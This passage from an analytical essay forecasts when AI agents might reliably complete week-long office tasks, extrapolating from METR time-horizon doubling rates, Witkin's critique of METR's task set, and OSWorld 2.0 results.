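The nine-hour estimate changes the fast date very little, because a horizon of 3.1 hours in May that doubles every four months also reaches about nine hours in November. This mildly supports the four-month pace, but the estimate is based on the index and assumes that the old link between index and horizon still holds, and nobody measured the nine-hour horizon on tasks.

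The projected date depends more on the pace of doubling than on the starting point. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times longer or shorter, the date moves by about five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower. If Anthropic's twofold acceleration applied to horizons everywhere and cut the doubling time from four months to two, the 3.7 doublings would take seven months and end in December 2026. But if the 80% horizon on real tasks keeps doubling only every 19 months, as the rough curves for OpenAI suggest, agents would need more than 11 years to get from 16 minutes to a week.

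Even on the hopeful dates, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 80% success would spoil one week-long job in five.

### Why office work may take longer

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, partly because a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR's own researchers acknowledge. No task involves other people or agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. An expense claim, by contrast, involves a host who sends a refund, an accounts department with its own habits, and a submission that the agent can't undo.

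Witkin points out that no model completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks in METR's original study. Those models are long out of date, so the figure shows that messiness matters but not how much it matters now. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

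OSWorld 2.0 gives a rough estimate of the gap between agents' time horizons on office tasks and on software. An agent with an 80% horizon of three hours on office tasks would finish roughly 80% of the benchmark or more, and no agent has come near that. An agent that finishes half of the tasks has a 50% horizon of very roughly 1.6 hours, the median task length. That is about a tenth of the 50% horizon METR measured for Mythos Preview on software. The true gap is probably wider, because the agents that finish half of OSWorld 2.0 are newer than Mythos Preview. Converting benchmark scores into horizons is imprecise, since agents also fail many of the short tasks.

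A tenfold gap adds 3.3 doublings. It would delay the date for a 40-hour week of office work, at 80% success, from August 2027 to about September 2028 at the faster pace, and from July 2028 to about June 2030 at the slower one. The later dates assume that the gap stays the same size. Developers could narrow it by building practice environments for long office tasks, as they have for short ones. It would widen if agents kept improving mainly at work that a program can check.
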